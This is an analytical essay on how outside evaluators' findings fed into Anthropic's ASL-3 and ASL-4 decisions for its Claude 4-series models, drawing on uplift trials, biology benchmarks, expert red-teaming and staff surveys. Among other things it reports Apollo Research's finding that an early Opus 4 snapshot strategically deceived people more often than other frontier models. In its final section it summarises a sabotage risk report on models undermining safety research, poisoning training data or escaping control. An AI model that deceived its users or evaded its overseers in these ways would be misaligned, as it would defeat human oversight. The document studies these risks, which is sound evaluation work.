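Anthropic kept the bound at 2.8 even though the scoring rubric had changed. The new rubric lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by about 27%, while Opus 4 was only about 10% below the bound. If the Claude 4 ratios had been higher under the old rubric by the same proportion, Opus 4 would have been at about 3.5, well above the bound, and Sonnet 4 at about 2.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, because the plans were different and had different strengths. But Deloitte's choices about what makes a good plan could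 clearly change a ratio by more than the gap between Opus 4 and the bound.

### What the specialists reported

In the three-day red-teaming, Deloitte's staff looked for points where a weapons project would get stuck and judged whether Claude could help someone past them. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the acquisition process. They also noted some improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and placed it clearly below Opus 4.

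Neither model was reliable in every area. Opus 4 gave more accurate and complete answers in some areas but did badly in other important ones. Both models made critical errors that, in Anthropic's words, would have prevented success "for many actors". Three months earlier, Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors without that qualification. If the change was deliberate, it implies that some attackers could have worked around the newer models' errors.

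These are Anthropic's summaries, and Deloitte's reports remain unpublished. The Sonnet 4 summary implies that releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would not meaningfully increase risk. The Opus 4 summary is less direct on this question, since a model can increase the risk at some steps while a would-be attacker still fails at others. It omits which steps Deloitte meant, how large the increase was, and whether Deloitte's staff agreed. Anthropic shared its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers, so they knew more than the public about how it had used their findings.

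According to Anthropic, several outside red-teaming partners noticed a change, as Deloitte had, and reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". The remark appears in a passage about stronger results on weapons-related tests, next to a mention of "more concerning behavior in expert red-teaming sessions". Anthropic does not name the partners, say how many there were or quote any of them. "Differently" could mean that the model knew more, that it could sustain a long project better, or that it behaved in unfamiliar ways. The remark is good evidence that experienced testers saw something new, but it does not show how close they thought the model was to the threshold.

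### Scores on the other tests

There were now two long virology tasks, and they produced the most alarming scores. On the first, Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 83%, above the 80% line for ruling ASL-3 in. On the second, it scored 72% when a success in any of five attempts counted. Anthropic said these results increased its concern, but it did not treat the 83% score as proof that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

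Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic correctly observed that these scores were below the rule-in line, but they were also above the rule-out line. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic therefore needed evidence from other tests to justify keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The uplift trial and Deloitte's red-teaming both provided some support.

The virology scores are hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both of Sonnet 4's scores are lower than the 69.7% Anthropic had published for 3.7 Sonnet. The earlier test was a single task scored by the most conservative method, so the tasks or the scoring must have changed. For the second task, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, which makes sense for a cautious assessment but may overstate what the released models could do.

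Both new models beat the expert average on 17 of Deloitte's 33 knowledge questions, far short of the threshold of 27. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a typical expert would also beat that average on about half the questions, or 16 or 17. A score of 17 therefore suggests that a model knows about as much as an expert, which would help a novice a great deal. Stein-Perlman also counted this threshold among the "absurd" ones.

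The knowledge scores are also unreliable. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 18, one more than it had reported in February. A one-question difference between models is not meaningful on a test of this size. Anthropic has kept the questions private, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) pointed out that the company did not provide even a redacted example. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the questions ask for facts anyone could look up or for the reasoning and planning an attacker would need.

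On SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test, Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 did worse, which was unexpected, though all three beat the human experts. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call the test saturated, because the highest-scoring model at the time, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8%. They were right that the test could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, even if it could no longer rule out ASL-3.

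On SecureBio's DNA screening test, each model produced designs that would either work or get past the checks, but no model managed both for any of the ten pathogens tested. This is the most clearly reassuring result from the automated tests, although it covers only one possible obstacle to an attacker.

On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three of four parts but did much worse at interpreting figures. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not repeat its February warning that the test could no longer rule out ASL-3.

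Reed and colleagues checked the reporting of Anthropic's biology benchmarks against STREAM, a standard for describing such tests. The reporting of no single test met more than 11 of 23 criteria, even counting those met only in part. Competitors' reports had gaps too, and Ho and Berg found that Anthropic gave more detail than any other developer they examined. STREAM did not cover uplift trials or red-teaming, so Reed and colleagues did not assess Anthropic's reporting of the two tests in which Deloitte's judgement mattered most.

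### Could Opus 4 help experts?

Three further biology tests concerned ASL-4. In one, an unnamed specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing the design of biological weapons with several model snapshots that had no safety training. The specialist found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place, but was about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safety training. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

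This seems to conflict with the view that Opus 4 was unlike any earlier model, but both could be true if it improved mostly at explaining and organising existing knowledge, which helps novices more than experts. However, the specialist's view is only one person's judgement after two days.

Results were similar on SecureBio's creative biology questions. Opus 4 averaged 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41% and Sonnet 4 37%, with overlapping error margins of 8 to 10 points. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. The test had no human baseline, though SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. If that estimate was right, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already outscored experts on this test. Anthropic warned that comparing each model only with the last one could hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level.

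The third test consisted of six computational biology tasks from Faculty.ai, whose specialists also read the models' transcripts. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of the tasks. On one of the other two, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs scored above that line. Some answers came from published literature or from what the models had learned in training, so Anthropic gave these scores less weight as evidence about the models' ability to do new research.

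### Outside tests in other areas

Outsiders again mainly supplied the tests for software and hacking. On METR's near-duplicates task, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the 20% limit. Opus 4 solved two of the four hacking challenges that required attacks across a network, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collaborated on three larger simulated networks, but Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better on them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The government institutes' tests of Opus 4 also covered hacking.

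The bluntest outside advice concerned deception rather than weapons. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through deception, but advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

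Anthropic had also observed similar behaviour. It attributed most of this to a fault that made the snapshot too willing to follow harmful instructions, and corrected it in later training. Many of Apollo's tests had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which made them a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but concluded from its own tests of similar scenarios that the released version behaved roughly like other models.

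## Did those findings produce the ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4, or confirm it?

The findings mostly confirmed a decision Anthropic had already made. Some time after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it did not yet know whether the model needed them. Anthropic later included outside specialists' findings on Opus 4 in its published justification. Those findings would have made a return to ASL-2 hard to defend, but they probably did not change the level. They could have had more influence on Claude Sonnet 4's level, which Anthropic had not settled in advance.

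Anthropic has not published dates for the advance decision, the outside testers' reports or the final determination, so parts of this answer are inference.

### February to May 2025

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's documents. One comes from *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), a TIME article for which Billy Perrigo interviewed the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. The undated events are in their most likely order.

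| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 and warns that its next model may need ASL-3 |
| Undated, after 24 February | Anthropic decides to apply stronger protections to its "next, most advanced model" |
| 31 March | Version 2.1 of the RSP adds CBRN-4, the weapons threshold that leads to ASL-4 |
| Undated, probably March or later | Deloitte, other specialists and the government institutes test Opus 4 |
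| May, before the launch | Kaplan tells TIME that Anthropic is "trying to be proactively prepared" |
| 14 May | Version 2.2 of the RSP narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| Undated, by 22 May | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer determine both models' levels |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 |

In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic placed the advance decision after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that it "proactively decided" on ASL-3 "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4". Both descriptions fit any date in the 87 days between the two launches.

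Whether outside testers' findings could have influenced the decision depends on when Anthropic made it. Anthropic trained Opus 4 on web pages from as late as March, so outsiders can hardly have tested anything close to the finished model before then. Anthropic would have had to decide without their findings in early March, but may have had weeks of their results by early May. Because Anthropic tested snapshots throughout training, even an early decision could have drawn on the company's own first results.

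The two policy changes suggest that Anthropic expected to use ASL-3 soon. After any move to ASL-3, its policy requires Anthropic to check that the model does not need ASL-4, and it had no ASL-4 threshold for weapons until it added CBRN-4 on 31 March. The May change reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect against. According to Anthropic's policy page, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, eight days before Anthropic released its first model under that standard. This is only circumstantial evidence, because a company might make either change with no particular model in mind.

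### Signs that the level was already settled

Anthropic wrote that it would apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted to have the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice at running and improving them. Neither reason depends on how Opus 4 performed in any test.

Anthropic's testing priorities support the same conclusion. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4, although it described the tests' general aim more broadly in the previous sentence. If Anthropic had hoped to keep Opus 4 at ASL-2, ruling out ASL-3 for that model would have been the most important task.

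ASL-3 protections also take a long time to build. Anthropic said in October 2024 that its teams were already working on the deployment safeguards, and it tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Opus 4 was available. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the security controls. By the launch, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just within the 5–10% that the standard anticipated. A Deloitte report in April could not have prompted all this work in time for a release in May.

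Without that preparation, an alarming report would have delayed the release. Kaplan hinted at this concern when he told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." Once the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could accept alarming findings about Opus 4 without delaying its release. This made it easier for the company to listen to outside testers, but it also left less for their findings to change.

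Kaplan's remark about being prepared does not prove that Anthropic had already decided. He was describing safeguards that Anthropic was still finalising, and the company may have been preparing them before deciding whether to apply ASL-3.

Even if Anthropic had not decided on ASL-3 in advance, it would have had to explain away a score of 83% on one of the virology tasks, which was above its own threshold for ruling ASL-3 in. Outsiders helped build the test, but Anthropic ran it. The final, safety-trained models did better on this task than the versions without safety training, so the 83% was probably a late result. It probably did not prompt the plan to use ASL-3, but it would have made the plan hard to abandon.

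### Signs that the findings counted

Anthropic also described the decision as a consequence of testing. In the system card, it wrote that its tests had left the ASL-3 question open for Opus 4, and that this "led to our precautionary decision" to use the stronger protections. In the abstract, it used the vaguer phrase "Informed by the testing described here".

In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic justified the step with two observations about Opus 4. The model had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside red-teaming partners had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The first observation also depended on outsiders, because they had helped to build or grade the tasks.

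These statements are compatible with an advance decision if Anthropic would have dropped the plan after sufficiently reassuring results. It had promised protections for a model whose status was unclear, but that promise did not cover a model that was clearly below the threshold. If Anthropic would have returned such a model to ASL-2, every worrying finding about Opus 4 helped keep the stronger protections in place. Anthropic said at launch that it might remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It is less clear whether it would have removed them before launch, since it also wanted the practice.

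Some results supported keeping Claude Opus 4 at ASL-2. The uplift ratio and the weapons knowledge score were both within their limits, and the model had not produced a workable DNA design that evaded screening. In February, Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ASL-2 on similarly mixed results, partly because Deloitte's assessment was reassuring. For Opus 4, Deloitte reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, so Anthropic could not use the same argument.

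But the other evidence had also become worse. The virology score had passed the rule-in line, and Anthropic considered the uplift result close enough to its bound to prevent a rule-out by itself. For the red-teaming to have been decisive, two things would both have to be true:

1. Anthropic would have abandoned its plan if it had been able to rule out ASL-3.
2. Without the red-teaming, the remaining evidence would have been good enough to rule it out.

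If each of these were as likely as not, and they were independent, the chance that both were true would be 25%. The virology and uplift results make the second much less likely than 50%. If its probability is 10%, the chance of both falls to 5%. These probabilities are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that make the red-teaming likely to have been decisive. It did contribute to the decision, because Anthropic gave it as one of its reasons.

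Press coverage on launch day was simpler. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), wrote that Opus 4 had triggered ASL-3 after safety evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. He was summarising Perrigo's article, which attributed the finding to "internal testing". Lovely did not say whether the evaluators were Anthropic staff or outsiders, so his account does little to show whose findings mattered. Kaplan told Perrigo that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than Google search and earlier models in the uplift trials. Perrigo noted that biosecurity experts had graded the trials, but not that the experts were from Deloitte.

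The clearest claim that test results caused the decision comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the two people who made the determination. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that by mid-2025 language models might already have been providing substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", and that this "led to us deciding" that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

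Amodei's account is first-hand, but he wrote it eight months later in a few sentences of a long essay, and he left out the advance decision. He also credited "our measurements" without mentioning outside testers. His "doubling or tripling" resembles the uplift trial's ratio of 2.53. If he had that trial in mind, he was relying on Deloitte's grades and somewhat overstating what they showed, because the trial compared the quality of written plans, not anyone's chance of building a weapon.

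### Did results on the previous model prompt the plan?

If Anthropic settled the level before outside testers reported on Opus 4, the testers' work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have mattered more. Deloitte had taken part in most of that model's biology tests, and Anthropic based its warning about the next model on what it saw in that testing. In its later report, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some improvement on weapons-related tasks and that future models would soon be near or past the threshold. Immediately after that explanation, it described its decision to set the level for Opus 4 in advance.

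So outside findings may have helped to raise the level of Opus 4 one model early. This is an inference from the order of events in Anthropic's documents, and the company has not credited any outsider with prompting the plan. The inference fits how others understood the warning, as *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, the blog post that accepted the ASL-2 determination, has a section headed "ASL-3 is Coming Soon".

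Deloitte's verdict at the time was reassuring, however. Several of the tests that relied on outsiders also showed little change. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model performed about as well as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the uplift trials, on the weapons knowledge questions and on SecureBio's virology test. These results could show that Claude models were already fairly close to the threshold, but not that they were approaching it quickly. The red-teaming is better evidence of a trend, because Deloitte's staff found that the newer model was sometimes more accurate. Anthropic could also have predicted trouble from the general pace of progress, which it mentioned in the launch announcement and could observe without biosecurity specialists.

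One of the worrying results from February, the uplift ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell when Deloitte updated its rubric. If the higher figure helped persuade Anthropic to plan for ASL-3, the company acted partly on a number that its own contractor later revised. The plan still turned out to be prudent, because Opus 4 came close to the bound even under the new rubric.

Outside testers' results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to use ASL-3 safeguards on its next top model. They were one of several inputs to a forecast that Anthropic might well have made without them. The results cannot explain why Anthropic was building the safeguards, because that work was already under way by October 2024.

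### Sonnet 4 as a comparison

Sonnet 4 is the closest thing to a control case. Anthropic assessed it alongside Opus 4, under the same policy and with mostly the same tests, and the same two people determined its level. Of the two models, Deloitte was worried only about Opus 4, and Anthropic assigned ASL-3 only to Opus 4.

We would expect this whether or not Deloitte's opinion changed the outcome, because most of the other evidence separated the two models in the same way. Opus 4 did better in the uplift trial and on both virology tasks. The advance decision also separated them, since it covered only the most advanced model. Anthropic might therefore have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 even if their results had been identical.

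The comparison is more useful for understanding Sonnet 4, whose level was still undecided. Anthropic wanted to rule out ASL-3, but the model's virology scores were not enough to do so, and its reassuring uplift result came from an earlier snapshot. Anthropic's summary of the case for ASL-2 therefore also cited Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed similarly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

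That comparison is only as reliable as the earlier judgement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe at ASL-2, which also relied on Deloitte. If the firm's specialists underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finding Sonnet 4 similar to it would have repeated the mistake.

The first row of this table is fact. The others are inferences about what would probably have happened to each model if some of the outside evidence had been missing.

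| Evidence removed | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ASL-3 | ASL-2 |
| Deloitte's red-teaming | ASL-3, almost certainly | ASL-2, probably |
| All outside work on biology | ASL-3, almost certainly | ASL-3, probably |

The last row follows from the burden of proof. Without outsiders' questions, tasks and grades, Anthropic would have had almost no published evidence about biology to support ASL-2 for either model. It could have built its own tests or hired other specialists, so the row shows a dependence on outside expertise, but not on Deloitte in particular. Still, it suggests that outside work in May 2025 did more to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 than to move Opus 4 to ASL-3.

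Anthropic also had more to lose from an alarming finding about Sonnet 4. The ASL-3 classifiers make a model more expensive to run and sometimes block legitimate requests, and Anthropic had already accepted these drawbacks for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. If Deloitte had reported that Sonnet 4 substantially increased risk, Anthropic's response would have been a much better test of outside influence than anything that happened with Opus 4.

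### Did Opus 4 actually need ASL-3?

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 at release without having found that the model's abilities required it. Kaplan told Perrigo that the model was close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the risk, but that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky.

Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 if a model has crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, or if Anthropic cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic summarised the rule correctly, then presented the use of ASL-3 as an example of applying a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

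That was a fair description of the plan when Anthropic made it. But by launch day, the company had conceded that it could not rule out ASL-3, and its own policy no longer allowed it to release the model under ASL-2. This would be true even if the evaluation was unfinished, as Anthropic might reply, because it would not then have met the burden of proof.

The outside findings may therefore have had an effect even though the level stayed the same. Before the results came in, Anthropic was using ASL-3 voluntarily and could have changed its mind. Each result that made it harder to rule out the need for ASL-3 helped turn that choice into an obligation. Anthropic could then no longer lower the level without new evidence.

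Lovely's main complaint was that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to do by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy still lacked.

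He was right about the policy, although Anthropic did describe several ASL-4 tests in the system card it published that day. The dispute matters because ruling out ASL-4 was the firmest conclusion Anthropic reached about Opus 4's abilities. In biology, that conclusion relied partly on one outside expert's two days with the model.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2, but it does not appear to have published the outcome. None of the updates on its policy page between the launch and May 2026 mentions one, and its corrections to the system card in July and September 2025 did not change its conclusion about ASL-3. In September 2025 Anthropic still called the decision precautionary. It was waiting for evidence from a larger laboratory study, which it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum, on whether AI can help non-experts do expert-level work.

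Amodei's essay does not clearly answer the question. He wrote that Opus 4 "needed" ASL-3, but also that tests in mid-2025 showed Anthropic's models "starting to get close to the threshold", which falls short of crossing it. By the time he wrote it, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, so it had little reason to settle the question for an older model.

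## Did outside findings help keep later models below ASL-4?

Outside findings helped in biology, but Anthropic relied on its own staff to judge whether a model could do AI research. The company set levels for several models between releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and rewriting its policy in February 2026. Outside specialists supplied much of the biological evidence that kept Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 below ASL-4. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used automated tests and comparisons with earlier models.

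The last column of the table uses the labels defined in the first section.

| Model | Level | Outside evidence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | ASL-3 | No new assessments; those of Opus 4 carried over | Contributory at most |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | ASL-3 | Automated biology tests built with outsiders | Contributory |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | ASL-2 | None in Anthropic's stated reason | Untraceable |
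| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | ASL-3 | Deloitte's virology trial; a biosecurity expert's red-teaming | Contributory in biology, none in AI research |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | ASL-3 | Two uplift trials; expert red-teaming | Contributory in biology, none in AI research |
| Opus 4 and 4.1 (reviewed October 2025) | ASL-3, already set | METR's review of a report on sabotage | Confirmatory |

In biology, ruling out ASL-4 means showing that a model is below CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic also refers to ruling out ASL-4 for AI research in its system cards, although a model at AI R&D-4 requires only ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals.

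### Levels set by comparison

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as a precaution, just as it had released Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the policy required no new tests. The company ran some automated tests anyway, but it did not arrange uplift trials, expert red-teaming or new government testing. It wrote that the outside assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant". Opus 4.1 did slightly better than Opus 4 on one of the two long virology tasks and slightly worse on the other.

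Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" either, and Anthropic again skipped uplift trials and outside red-teaming in biology. Anthropic had prepared to use ASL-3 before testing finished. Because Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on many automated tests, Anthropic gave it the same ASL-3 protections, but said it still had not determined whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

That comparison is a good reason for at least ASL-3, but it cannot show that ASL-3 is enough, because a model that outperforms its predecessor may need stronger protections. To rule out ASL-4 in biology, Anthropic used six computational tasks developed with Faculty.ai. A task counts towards a rule-out if the model's average score stays below a lower bound that outside partners helped to set. Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below the bound on only three of the six tasks, yet Anthropic described it as "well below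 our ASL-4 rule-out thresholds". As it had for Opus 4, Anthropic discounted some high scores because models can find or remember published answers. That is fair, but discounting a high score does not show that the model lacks the ability.

For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the question was whether it needed ASL-3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says the model is classified as ASL-2 because "our safety testing" showed only limited weapons risks.

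### An expert's warning about Opus 4.5

Outside biologists again took part in Anthropic's full assessment of Opus 4.5. Deloitte designed the main trial and its scoring rubric. People with PhD-level expertise had four days to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with Opus 4.5 and some with only the internet. Anthropic had registered two warning thresholds in advance for the Opus 4.5 group, an average score more than twice that of the internet group and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

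The score ratio was 1.97, and the average number of critical failures was 5.8. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8% on average, which implies about 34% for the internet group, so one more percentage point would have raised the ratio to 2. The failure count was further from its threshold. Anthropic called both thresholds highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. Crossing either would have been a warning, not proof that the model had reached CBRN-4.

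The trial also suggests that Claude models were becoming more useful to experts, but it is hard to tell how quickly. Participants with Opus 4 had averaged 8.36 critical failures, but they had only two days, so some of the later improvement may have come from the extra time. The ratios are a fairer comparison because each trial had its own internet group. They rose from 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

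The clearest outside evidence against ruling out ASL-4 came from an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity who spent two days questioning Opus 4.5. The expert found that it made fewer critical errors than earlier models and, unlike them, produced some creative and credible ideas for enhanced biological threats. The expert also assessed whether releasing the model would meaningfully help specialists develop new threats, but Anthropic did not publish the report's conclusion on this.

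Anthropic called the findings "a preliminary early warning sign" and said it would do more testing. It summarised its outside red-teamers' work as showing "some increase in risk, but not enough to require additional protections". The summary does not make clear whether the red-teamers or Anthropic judged that the increase did not require more protections. CAISI, the US government institute, also spent at least two to three days red-teaming the model in biology, but Anthropic published no findings from this.

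The automated tests offered little reassurance. Opus 4.5 scored 52% on SecureBio's creative biology questions, while biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of them. The model beat human experts on a test of basic bioinformatics and exceeded the lower bound on three of Faculty.ai's six tasks. The case for ruling out CBRN-4 therefore depended mostly on the critical failures in Deloitte's trial and on the red-teaming.

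Anthropic conceded that the rule-out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like", partly because it knew too little about state weapons programmes. Elsewhere in the same system card, it judged current models to be "significantly far away from the CBRN-4 threshold". Almost the same sentence appears in the Sonnet 4.5 card, so it may have been carried over. The first statement is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

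### A new warning line for Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic considered its automated ASL-4 biology tests largely saturated. For Opus 4.6, it "relied primarily on uplift trials and expert red-teaming". The trials included a new one that tested creativity. Anthropic may have added it in response to the expert's warning about Opus 4.5, but does not say so.

Twenty molecular biology PhDs took part in the creativity trial, some with Claude and some with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently. Anthropic had decided in advance that the result would count as worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants succeeded fully.

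Participants with Claude scored about twice as high as those without it. But Anthropic reported that no plan was "broadly judged by experts as highly creative or likely to succeed", so the reassuring conclusion depended on the graders' opinion. The word "broadly" leaves room for some graders to have disagreed. Opus 4.6 did not do significantly better than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also repeated Deloitte's virology trial, but changed the warning threshold after further analysis and consultation with experts. A model would now trigger the warning only if participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, instead of 4.5. Anthropic does not mention the ratio of 2 that Opus 4.5 had almost reached in its description of the new threshold.

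A rough calculation lends some support to the change. Suppose a protocol can fail at 18 independent points. With a 25% chance of failure at each point, the old line, only about 1 protocol in 180 would have no critical failures (0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.6%). With a 10% chance, the new line, about 1 in 7 would have none (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%). If one failure ruins a protocol, the old line would have set off the warning long before people could regularly write usable ones. However, CBRN-4 concerns state programmes, whose scientists could find and correct some of the mistakes, so an early warning might still have been useful.

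The new threshold probably made no difference to Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported slightly lower uplift and slightly more critical errors than for Opus 4.5, so the model presumably would not have crossed the old thresholds either. The change could matter more for later models. Anthropic does not specify whether the experts it consulted were outsiders. If they were, they helped decide how good a model must be before this trial's results raise concern.

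The red-teamers were less worried about Opus 4.6 than the expert had been about Opus 4.5. They found it very useful for summarising literature and brainstorming, but not consistently useful for new or creative problems. It also presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence, which would make it harder for users to pick out the good ones. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, but warned that the margin for ruling out ASL-4 for future models was narrowing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

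Without the trials and the red-teaming, Anthropic would have had little published evidence for keeping either model below ASL-4 in biology. No single finding was clearly decisive, because the trials and the red-teaming supported each other and Anthropic could have hired other specialists. Anthropic also had a strong reason to want to rule out ASL-4, because failing to do so could have delayed a release. It had ASL-3 protections ready when it tested Opus 4 but had never fully defined ASL-4. Nothing published shows that this incentive affected the decisions.

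### Who judged the AI research threshold?

For Opus 4.1, Anthropic considered a few automated tests sufficient to rule out AI R&D-4, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it also asked its own researchers and engineers.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Thought it could replace a junior researcher | Main automated research score (limit 60%) |
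|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 51.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 | 60.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | Most short-task limits exceeded |

The survey mattered little for Sonnet 4.5, which was below the limit anyway. Opus 4.5 narrowly exceeded it and also passed most thresholds in another set of research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 from test scores alone. It asked for the judgment of 18 employees, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. None thought the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

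Anthropic's rule for this survey was lenient. A model passed if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below 3×. Eight of the 18 participants could have said yes without affecting the result. The median improvement was 100% (2×), but the mean was 220% (3.2×), so the model would have failed if Anthropic had used the mean. The median is a sensible choice for a small survey with a few extreme answers, but some of the people who knew the model best evidently found it extremely useful.

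Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4.6 based mainly on its staff survey and on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. None of the 16 survey participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher with current or near-future tools. Some thought it would already be close to doing so with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and manage a long task.

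Employees can judge well whether a model can do a job at their own company, but they have an interest in its success. An outside measure was available from METR, which estimates the "time horizon" of AI models. This is roughly the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR (2026) published estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not give them as a reason for either determination.

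Anthropic also made the threshold matter less. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Each report would meet the standard for the written case that AI R&D-4 requires. Since these models would already have ASL-3 security, Anthropic would comply with its policy whether or not they had crossed the threshold. It prepared such a report for Opus 4.6 but planned to publish it only after the launch. METR's review (2026) appeared in March, after the level was settled.

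### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

Anthropic had piloted this kind of report, with an outside review, in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for possible future obligations. The report covered harmful actions a model might take on its own, such as undermining safety research, poisoning later models' training data or escaping Anthropic's control. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of such actions by Opus 4 contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but "not completely negligible".

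Its argument rested largely on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe.

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025 and covered a final draft of 26 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the following:

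- the full report and the version with redactions
- a draft of the internal review by the Alignment Stress Testing team
- sample data from its alignment tests of the Claude 4 models
- the internal evidence it had used to rule out the AI research threshold for Opus 4
- written and spoken answers to METR's questions
- permission to ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4

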